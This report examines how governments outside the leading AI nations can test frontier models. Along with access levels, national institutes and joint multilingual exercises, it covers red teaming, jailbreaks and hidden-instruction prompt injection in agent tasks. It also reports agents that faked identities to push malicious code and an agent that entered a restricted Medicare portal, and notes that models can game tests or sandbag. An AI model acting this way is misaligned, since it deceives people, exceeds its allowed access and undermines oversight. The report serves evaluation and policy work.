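# Building government capacity to evaluate frontier AI outside the leading AI nations

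## How frontier AI models are tested, and which governments test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting text, producing images and writing software, and other firms can adapt it for their own uses. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the strongest ones, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Governments outside these two leading AI nations, including the United Kingdom's, depend largely on models that companies built in other jurisdictions.

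Governments want to assess the risks of frontier AI models before the models reach their citizens, or at least soon after. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides these risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, from unreliable answers to loss of human control; and systemic effects on jobs and people's autonomy. An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The results can change what companies release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

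### Four kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), reported one such result to Parliament from the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models in Britain. The institute found that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend.

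Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it can do. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when a person asks, as all of them presumably can. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

Safeguard tests check how well a model's safeguards stop users from getting dangerous answers. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* also reports that finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's rules,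 now takes testers longer than the minutes it once did.

Finally, a government may want to know how a model performs in one use, such as sorting benefit claims or answering patients' questions in a clinic. Scores on general tests are a poor guide to this. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged" because a leading system can answer expert science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture. A test for a specific use therefore needs the local forms, the local language and the people who do the work.

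Testers who confuse these kinds of test draw wrong conclusions. A model may refuse to explain how to attack a power station because it doesn't know how or because a safety filter blocks the answer, and testers can find out which only by testing it with the filter off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the guardrails on a commercial product can hide the full capabilities of the underlying model.

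### One evaluation, from threat to report

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into a hospital's computer network. It first chooses the threat to test, specifying who the attackers are, how skilled they are and what they want. This takes little equipment but a lot of knowledge about real attackers. State bodies have an advantage here because, as the think tank CEPA points out, they hold national security information that the developers lack.

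Next, specialists turn the threat into tasks whose results can be checked. For the hospital, they might build a simulated network, plant a file on its best-protected machine and count the attempt as a success if the model retrieves the file. They need practising security engineers to write such tasks and servers to run the simulation. For a test of biological knowledge, they need biologists instead of security engineers. Designing the tasks also takes time. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less can seldom design new methods or adapt old ones, so they rely on public question sets and basic prompting.

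The team must then obtain the model. If it is unreleased, the team must negotiate with the developer over confidentiality, security, what the testers may see and for how long, so it needs lawyers and a secure place to keep what it receives. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators had about one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in 2025.

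To test a model, engineers connect it to software tools and to a program that feeds each result back to it, a setup called scaffolding. They try different instructions until they are fairly sure they have gotten the model's best performance. They repeat each task many times because the same model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. Testing requires software engineers, computing power, a sealed environment and a testing framework (the UK institute offers its own, Inspect, for free).

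*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes an incident that shows why sealing the test environment matters. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that pursue tasks through software tools with little supervision, took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK institute was evaluating them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring what it did. Since this happened at one of the best-staffed testing bodies in the world, a new unit with five people should probably think hard before running such agents at all.

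The next step is scoring. A computer can check whether the model retrieved the file, but people who know both the subject and the statistics still have to read the records of failed runs to see whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or had a broken tool. They can miss a dangerous capability or report one that doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a reassuring score may be weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

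A minister can learn little from a raw score, such as 14 tasks out of 20. Testers therefore compare the model with people, for instance by timing skilled professionals on the same tasks, or by measuring how far novices get with and without the model's help. The "length" of a task in Narayan's figure is a measure of this kind. To establish a human baseline, testers have to recruit and pay participants, and they need a laboratory if the tasks involve lab work.

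The report then goes to the company, to government and sometimes to the public. The UK red team passes its findings to the developers, who try to fix the weaknesses and report back. CEPA credits the institute with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 related to biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the model's release in 2025. Whoever writes the report needs to be able to explain uncertainty to officials and know which details to withhold, because a full transcript of a successful attack would show readers how to repeat it.

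### What testers may see

How much of this a team can do depends heavily on its access to the model. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next fragment of text. White-box access lets testers see everything inside the model, including its activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and retrain it however they like.

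In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that combine these degrees of model access with the information and time evaluators also need.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, before release; includes the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and filters that testers can switch off | Adds retraining on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, retraining towards any objective, and the filters themselves |
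| Information | Operating instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about the company's own tests, design and performance of the safety filters | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
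| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the result |

AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a customer's account does. A ministry that tests a public chatbot through a paid account falls below AL1, the lowest level on this scale, because the filters are on, query limits may prevent a statistically sound result, and the model has already been released to the public. Even so, AL1 supports only what Charnock and colleagues call basic assurance.

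Black-box access limits what testers can establish. They cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent, because they cannot try everything a user might type, and the result depends on their skill. They cannot reliably find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on different behaviour. They will struggle to tell a weak model from one that is underperforming on purpose. They also cannot find out how the model would behave after an outsider retrained it, which matters wherever customers are allowed to retrain it. More documents from the company do not solve these problems. Charnock and colleagues argue that even an evaluator with the entire training dataset would find some flaws very hard to detect from outside.

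The evidence for white-box testing comes from models whose inner workings are already public, which weakens the case for deeper access. When the proposal appeared, no external evaluator had tried such testing on a closed model. Developers also have reason to be cautious, because log-probabilities alone can let an outsider work out a model's size and part of its design. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards can contain most of this risk, and that companies could provide AL2 now. By the time of the proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American institutes some of what AL2 includes, such as classifier scores and details of safeguard design. The researchers matched the three levels to the European code based on their own interpretation, since the code leaves the meaning of "appropriate" access open.

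### Closed and open-weight models

All this bargaining concerns closed models, which run on servers that the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on suitable hardware. A government with the necessary processors and engineers can therefore examine its internal workings, retrain it and test it for as long as it likes without asking permission. It still will not know what was in the training data or the results of the developer's own tests unless the developer publishes them.

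Open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier to be worth testing. The AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of such models, many of them Chinese, to speed their adoption around the world, and notes that they are hard to control after release. Testing an open-weight model can help a government decide whether to use it or prepare for its misuse, but no one can withdraw the model if the results are bad.

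### The national institutes

The UK founded its institute in 2023, the same year it held the first major AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. It is a research organisation inside a government department. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100 technical staff. It says its funding is £66 million per financial year and lists priority access to a share of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026), HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, announced a further £120 million for the institute, which may well cover several years.

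Britain is not one of the two leading AI nations, but it has one of the strongest testing institutes anywhere. According to CEPA, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body that received access to evaluate it, and it published its evaluation within a week. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, money and talent. Some of this would be hard for other countries to copy, because the institute recruited from Google DeepMind, which was already in London, and Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network with the United States.

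The institute is not a regulator and has no statutory right to examine models, a gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists among ten in British law. Developers cooperate voluntarily. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute already received the main recent frontier models before deployment and that legislation might follow one day, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Wählisch sees an awkward incentive in this arrangement, because an institute that criticises a company too sharply risks losing its next round of access, while the company may cite the government's testing without disclosing what the testers found.

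Although the United States is home to frontier developers, its public testing body is smaller and less settled than Britain's. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), matching an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Three of its senior officials were due to move to the White House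 (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In June, a House committee passed a bill to establish the centre in statute and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Wählisch lists other institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. CEPA adds Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having established institutes, but Germany's was still being set up. The government decided in June 2026 to create it, and in September four cities were still competing to host it and its mandate remained open. CEPA gives no budget or headcount for any of these smaller bodies.

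Nine countries and the European Union work together in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members exchange methods and have run joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models under a shared plan.

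Kenya is the only African member and the only lower-income state among the ten. It joined through its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes the country's part in the founding meeting but mentions no staff, budget or legal powers for a Kenyan institute. Membership is evidence of Kenya's diplomatic standing, but much weaker evidence that the country could run the hospital test above, from choosing the threat to writing the final report.

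## What makes a government's assessment independent

In 2025, after Kenya's institute had joined the network, its staff wrote ten tasks about fraud for an international test of AI agents, translated the full set into Kiswahili and marked the answers. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore's institute ran the tasks, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. Kenyan staff are co-authors of that report, but this doesn't show whether Kenya could have carried out the test alone or could repeat it on next year's model.

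*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators are independent if they can choose their questions, use their own judgement about methods and findings, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. They also need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts, so that they can test each new model as it appears. A team that is free to publish may be unable to repeat its tests if it loses its free computing credits, while a team with plenty of machines may have a contract that restricts what it can report.

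Taking part in a test and being credited for it are therefore not enough to make an assessment independent. Ten clinicians and researchers at African institutions co-authored a Spanish study that tested a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans in five African countries. They collected the images, while a team in Barcelona designed and trained the model and did the analysis.

Equipment matters less than one might expect. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware did not keep the African hospitals out of the analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute their exclusion to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, designed, ran and published its own study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors.

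### Minimum conditions for a single test

The closest thing to an agreed standard is AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Stosz and colleagues wrote it in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's launch event announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations.

Under the AEF-1 standard, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and revise their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and how they present the results, and be open about how they worked. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to write AEF-1, applies it to its assessments of unreleased models. It has also published its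 own reports on such models, including GPT-5.5, separately from the developers.

Developers that give evaluators good access may attach conditions, such as company-managed devices, activity logs and escorts, and they have sound security reasons to do so. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records can undermine their independence, or at least make outsiders doubt it. The paper also recommends rotating evaluators, since people who examine the same company repeatedly may grow too familiar with it. Regulators have not settled what independence to require of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what the EU's requirements should be.

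AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation by a team that already has access to the model. A ministry could meet every condition this year and have no access to the next model. Adan and colleagues add that such standards were mostly drafted by organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure, so their assumptions may not hold in poorer countries.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

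Adan and colleagues built the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) for the earlier question of whether an evaluator can get adequate access on its own terms and keep it.

Power over an AI evaluation can be divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what evaluators test, what counts as harm and how they score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access that the test depends on. Design authority has two levels, framework authority and content authority. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, such as the harm categories, metrics and automated scorers. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within those rules, and it carries much less weight when the two conflict.

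Access covers who is eligible, for how long, whether the evaluator can renew, and whether it runs the model itself or works on outputs someone else produced. Adequacy covers whether the test is rigorous and whether it suits the place where its results will be used, since a sound English test may be useless in a Kiswahili-speaking clinic. Independence is the capacity to choose targets, publish results, repeat tests and continue testing without anyone's approval. Adan and colleagues grade independence as none, minimal, partial or high, and record credit such as co-authorship separately because it does not raise the grade.

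Crossing the two kinds of power gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or mostly | Others | Kenya in the test of AI agents |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI |
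| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in the test of AI agents |

Masakhane, a community of researchers on African languages, created AfroBench. They assembled 22 datasets in 64 languages and decided how to test models on them, but they ran the tests on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI, and such credits expire. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran hacking tests on its own account in an exercise that Britain led, but there is no record that it helped design them. In the Kenyan case, the institute gained some say over content and presumably some experience, so "extractive" is a harsh word, but it is accurate in that the institute did not keep the machinery.

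The framework is based on two sets of public documents. For the first, Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

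Four of the twelve projects were extractive collaborations, five were dependent innovation and three were constrained independence. Only Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti reached high independence. SAfriSenti is a South African collection of over 115,000 tweets in five languages, which its makers used to test sentiment models. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, and none has documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to an unreleased version of one. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all the AEF-1 conditions, although few academic evaluations anywhere would.

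Adan and colleagues concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They say the cases still show that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. But this also follows from their scale, which defines "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, so a team with design authority alone could not have scored higher.

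Adan and colleagues also code free credits inconsistently. They say they count a provider's free credits as partial infrastructure authority, and they do so for Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained a small language model on Microsoft's credits. But they code AfroBench's infrastructure as external, although it also ran on credits. Two of the twelve projects ran no models. The two most independent teams studied speech recognition and tweets, which is very different from testing whether a frontier model can break into a hospital's computer systems. The dataset is useful mainly for showing who controls what in African evaluation.

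### The three joint testing exercises

The second dataset covers the three joint testing exercises that the international network has published. Most of the participants are rich, so the dataset could have shown that all this is only a matter of money.

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, with unspecified input from other members of their international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented this pilot as a trial of method. The institutes used three public question sets, one of school mathematics, one of reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and one covering fourteen languages. Their mathematics scores initially differed, at 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for America. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their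 programs extracted the answer from the model's text and how long they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On reading comprehension, the model's scores ranged from 73.3 in the British institute's test to 82.7 in the American one, largely because the American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time on its instructions. A ministry that received only one of these scores could not have known that a different test setup might change it by nine points. The institutes found the causes because each had run the test itself and could compare its records with the others'.

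Only the Americans ran the fourteen-language set. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. But all the worked examples the Americans gave it were in English, and members later suggested that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Singapore and Japan led the main part, which examined whether safeguards hold in other languages. It tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit. Australia repeated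 the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones. A third model scored the answers, then people in each institute checked the scores in their own languages.

Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Other languages generally scored slightly worse than English, though within about 10 to 15%, but English scored below them on privacy. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category. In a common failure, the model gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. Each result comes from a single run, and for most languages few reviewers checked the scores.

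The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate part on hacking, which Britain led. This part tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the material. This time the members had agreed on a shared framework, Britain's Inspect, which avoided much of the pilot's confusion.

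In the agentic exercise of July 2025, the models could use tools to act. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages (the earlier list without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi). In some tasks, a malicious user asked the agent for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a third party. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them includes a password. All the tools were simulated.

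On average across the languages, a larger closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and a smaller open-weight model in about 23%. Seah and colleagues note that these rates are lower than in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks differed. Overall, the rates were only slightly higher in English than in the other languages, and the gap varied with the model and the kind of task. The figures are rough, because a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks and translation errors broke some of the tools.

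Britain again led the part on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models through Cybench and a second set of 79 tasks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of task set mattered far more than anything else. Letting the agents process 5 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 2.5 million brought almost no further successes. Technical faults in the test environment appeared in 13 to 40% of failed tasks, which may have made the models look weaker than they are.

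Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by October 2026. The network, now called NAAIMES, has turned to written guidance instead and published its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to set objectives, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep proper logs.

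### Who ran the models

Ten institutes took part in all three exercises, except for the United States, which took no part in the third, so there were 29 roles in total. Seven of these roles are unknown because the pilot report names only its three leaders. The argument therefore rests on the 22 documented roles.

The institutes that led an exercise always ran models in it. Singapore and Britain led, designed and ran tests in all three. Among the other members, Australia ran tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran them in the agentic one. Japan ran its own tests as a co-leader in February 2025, but five months later it only translated, checked and analysed results. Australia used outside researchers as well as civil servants. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)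 credits researchers from five outside bodies, including a national science agency's data unit and a university institute.

Kenya has no documented role in the pilot, but its part grew in the later exercises. In the multilingual exercise, its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. For the agentic exercise, they wrote new tasks and simulated tools on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, and helped analyse the hacking results. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. The Kenyan tasks referred to the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and its mobile-money service, M-Pesa, so Singapore's team had to substitute Airtel and Airtel Money in the Hindi version.

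There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. Four non-leading members did substantial design work on the agentic exercise, and Kenya is the only one of them with no recorded model runs. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but they found no dedicated computing power.

Income alone does not explain the division of labour, because Canada can afford processors and is in nearly the same position as Kenya. Canada translated, reviewed and analysed Cantonese and Farsi and helped with the hacking analysis, but it has no documented model runs. Perhaps Canada preferred to specialise, and perhaps Kenya did too. Adan and colleagues say they cannot tell from documents whether a country chose its role or was constrained to it, and they plan interviews to find out. The missing record also does not prove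 that Kenya never ran a model, since a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

They found that Kenya has no documented right to repeat the tests, but anyone with suitable hardware and a few engineers could rerun the multilingual exercise in Kiswahili without asking Singapore. Vij and colleagues state that its datasets and metrics are publicly available through Moonshot, and both of its models were open-weight. The agentic exercise is harder to repeat because one of its two agents was a closed model.

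### Automated scoring in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu

People cannot read every transcript of a large test, so evaluators increasingly let another model do the scoring. In the agentic exercise two models scored every task and human reviewers then judged the same tasks. The two disagreed with the humans in roughly 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the scorer, and disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most kinds of task. The institutes' own language reports give these rates of disagreement:

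| Language | Fraud, larger scorer | Fraud, smaller scorer | Leaks, larger scorer | Leaks, smaller scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |

The errors usually made the models look safer than they were. In one task a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the scorers classified the request as harmless. A government that relied on the automated scores in Kiswahili would have been falsely reassured fairly often.

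Adan and colleagues point out that the scorers did worst in the languages of the participants who had the least control over the scoring, but add that the records cannot establish that one caused the other. They have good reason to be cautious. The scorers did badly in Hindi even though Singapore, whose staff reviewed the results, had as much authority as any institute. In the multilingual exercise, Japanese had the highest disagreement rate, at 18.9%, even though Japan was a co-leader. Telugu followed at 15.0%, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5%.

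Ordinary technical causes probably explain much of the disagreement between the scorers and the Kenyan reviewers. The smaller scorer supports only English, according to its developer. The reviewers also found that both scorers had much more trouble with the weaker agent, which often gave unclear or incomplete answers. On fraud, the larger scorer disagreed with the reviewers on about 20% of the stronger agent's tasks and 40% of the weaker one's. Still, choosing the scorer is a matter of framework authority. The Kenyans recommended using more human reviewers fluent in Swahili and adapting the scorers to the language. They could have tried this themselves if they had controlled the scoring.

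### Three invented governments

The definition is easier to judge when it has to sort difficult cases, so consider three states that do not exist.

One government has a small public computing centre. Whenever an important open-weight model appears, the centre's engineers download it and run a set of tests written by the British institute. They can repeat the tests and publish the scores for as long as the centre has a budget. But they didn't design the tests, so if the tests don't cover mobile-money fraud, the centre will learn nothing about it, however good its results are. This is still a reasonable place to start, because engineers who can run other people's tests can begin to change them. The government's position is weaker with closed models, because the developer can end its access.

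The second state has no processors, but it employs people who know how fraudsters in its markets operate. They write tests, and a foreign institute runs them. This was roughly Kenya's role in 2025. The state gets answers to questions it cares about, but others control the timetable and the scoring, and it must ask again whenever the developer updates the model. How dependent it is will vary with the agreement. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint test lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and receive model access and computing power directly. They also want written terms that run for several years, automated scorers checked in each language, and the right to publish separately and keep the datasets. A state with all of this would have infrastructure authority in everything except the hardware. Even a state with only the scoring, the transcripts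 and a guaranteed rerun, but no direct access, would be better off than Kenya was.

The third state neither writes nor runs tests, but it has a handful of analysts who can scrutinize a foreign report. It does not meet the definition of independence, because it cannot choose what anyone tests or check a doubtful result. Its analysts can still find problems that the scores don't show. Canada's reviewers noticed that the multilingual exercise treated help with copying *The Waste Land* as a violation, although the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada. In the agentic exercise, they saw that one model scored as safer in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. They concluded that the models were simply worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, and predicted that safety would fall as their Farsi improved.

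Such analysts can give their government an independent judgement about its own decision, even though someone else did the evaluation behind it. They may well serve it better than engineers who run tests without understanding them. But they depend on what the foreign institute discloses, and they have nothing new to work on if it stops publishing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report enough for others to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, replicate it. It would still let them withhold sensitive details, such as material on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks, and a safety judgement may depend on those details.

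## Whether governments outside the leading nations need their own assessments

Even a few analysts are a significant expense for a lower-income state, and people who can test a language model could be doing other work for their government. The case for assigning them to AI assessment depends on four claims all being true: some risks differ from country to country; tests developed abroad miss or underweight those risks; a modest domestic assessment is good enough to inform a decision; and the government can act on the result, since even an accurate finding is otherwise of no use to it.

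### Risks that differ by country

A model can be more dangerous in one country than in another because it behaves differently there, or because the country is easier to harm.

Language is the best-documented cause of differences in model behaviour. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a handful of widely used ones. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum is an industry body, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. It cites *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), among other studies, as evidence that safety training can become less effective when users write in another language, especially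 one with little training data, or mix languages in one prompt.

Attackers can translate a request that the model would refuse in English, write it in a different script so that filters miss it, or hide an instruction in a foreign-language document that an AI agent will read. Ordinary users encounter subtler failures. In a Singaporean exercise that the Forum describes, more than 350 participants across nine Asian countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

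Developers may close these gaps themselves, since they can train on more languages and models improve quickly. But the Forum says it is unclear whether the failures come from the models or from the filters around them, so developers don't yet know what to fix. Improving a model's language skills can also make it more dangerous, as Canada's reviewers predicted for Farsi in the joint exercises.

Countries also differ in how well they can withstand a cyberattack. The World Bank's *Major trends shaping finance in emerging markets today* reports that 77% of emerging and developing economies with high financial-sector risk also have weak cyber defences. The figure is 12% for high-income countries, according to *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026) in Ghana's New Statesman. This compares the riskiest developing economies with all high-income countries, so it probably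 overstates the general gap. The World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2026* (2026) finds that weak financial institutions are especially vulnerable in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region from North Africa to Pakistan.

These figures describe countries, not AI models. A central bank that knows its banks have poor defences should repair them whichever model comes out next. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund, describes AI as speeding up and widening a familiar risk, the discovery of software flaws. Knowing how much faster flaws are being found would help a central bank decide what to repair first. It can get most of that information from foreign reports, but only its own staff can say which of its banks run the affected software.

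Australia learned in 2026 that a model can harm a country that has not deployed it. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task when it entered the portal. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files.

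The known damage was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But Hollingworth reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

The breach strongly suggests that governments outside the leading AI nations are exposed, but it is weak evidence that they need to test models. Australia already had a testing institute, which could hardly have tested a research model that OpenAI was using internally. Earlier notice and a better-protected portal would have helped more.

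### What tests made abroad leave out

Some risks are much the same in every country. A nerve agent has the same chemistry everywhere, and a model that can find a flaw in a common operating system can exploit it as easily in Nairobi as in London. A small state that tested models for chemical weapons and hacking abilities would repeat the British institute's work with fewer staff and worse access.

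It would also meet obstacles that larger institutes handle better. The Forum points out that a weapons test in a new language needs people with both native fluency and expertise in those weapons, and such people are scarce. Export controls may restrict who can see the questions. Each translator or translation service adds a risk that dangerous details could leak.

Even so, the Forum identifies two ways the danger of weapons advice varies by country. In a country with weak controls on access to biological materials, an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help. Some technical knowledge also exists mainly in other languages, so tests in English may understate what a model can supply. A biosecurity official can account for the country's own controls when reading a foreign report. But a small unit should test for dangerous knowledge in other languages only with partners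 and under tight security.

| Risk | Much the same everywhere | Varies by country | What a local test would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | The science and the model's grasp of it | Controls on materials; whether refusals hold in local languages | Little on the science, something on refusals |
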